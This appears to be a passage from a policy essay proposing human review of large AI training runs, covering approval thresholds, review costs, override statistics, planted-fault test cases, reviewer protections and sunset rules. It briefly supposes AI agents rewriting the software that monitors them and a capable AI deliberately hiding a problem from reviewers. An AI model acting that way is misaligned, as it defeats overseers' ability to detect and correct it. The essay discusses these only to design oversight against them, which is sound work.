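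The rule would first have to specify which decisions need human approval. It could require approval for any training run that used more than a set amount of computing power. A company might split a large run into several smaller ones to avoid this, so the rule would have to count all the training that went into one model. It should also cover major changes during a run, such as letting AI agents rewrite the software that monitors them. It should exclude routine experiments, or reviewers would soon be approving hundreds of requests a week.

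A review might take ten experts two weeks, starting only once they had the complete file, including original logs as well as summaries by the company's agents. If each expert cost $10,000 a week, the review would cost $200,000, or 0.04 per cent of a $500 million run. Waiting could cost much more. If the company's chips stood idle for those two weeks at $3 million a day, the delay would cost $42 million, giving the company a strong reason to lobby for a shorter review. Regulators could reduce this cost by letting the review begin while engineers were still preparing the data, and by letting the company use the chips for other approved work during the review.

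Override rates would reveal little about whether training runs are properly reviewed. If good reviewers would refuse one run in twenty and the company proposes ten a year, there is a 60 per cent chance that they would refuse none. A year without refusals would therefore not prove that the review was nominal. The company should also publish how often reviewers demanded changes, and why. The override rate is more useful for a power utility whose controllers review 2,000 planned switching operations a year, since rejecting 2 per cent would give 40 cases to study. The utility would need a different time rule too, because equipment that cuts off a damaged line has to act in a fraction of a second. A mandate could exempt those emergency actions and still require a controller to approve planned ones.

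With so few real refusals, test cases would be the best evidence of whether the reviewers of training runs can spot problems. The regulator could prepare fake files with serious faults, such as safety results copied from an older model or a period when someone had switched off the monitoring software. A panel that finds only half of such faults would have about a one-in-eighteen chance of finding eight or more out of ten, so ten cases would distinguish good panels from mediocre ones fairly well. The regulator would have to write new cases regularly, and some should imitate how a capable AI might deliberately hide a problem.

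A reviewer who refuses a run may delay a product that colleagues have worked on for months. The law should bar the company from dismissing reviewers for refusing a run or tying their pay to launch dates, and should let them take their concerns to CAISI. A refusal would stop the run until the company fixed the problem or CAISI overruled the reviewers in writing. Reviewers should be immune from lawsuits over honest mistakes, while the company stays liable. A union could also help, because AI researchers have scarce skills. If those at several companies bargained together, they could demand the right to refuse unsafe work without putting their own employer at a disadvantage.

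Legislators should reassess the mandate after about two years, but the default if they fail to agree matters as much as the date. A law that puts an operator in every truck should lapse unless they renew it, because keeping it too long could cause deaths, and railways kept firemen long after the job became unnecessary. A mandate covering AI training runs should stay in force unless they vote to change it, because a company could use even a short gap to start a run that nobody could undo.

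The reassessment should compare the reviewers with automated checking software on the same test cases. If the software found 95 per cent of the faults, and the reviewers found 60 per cent and none that the software had missed, Congress could stop paying ten experts to look for faults. It could still require a smaller group of people to read the software's findings and approve each run, with the same right to refuse.
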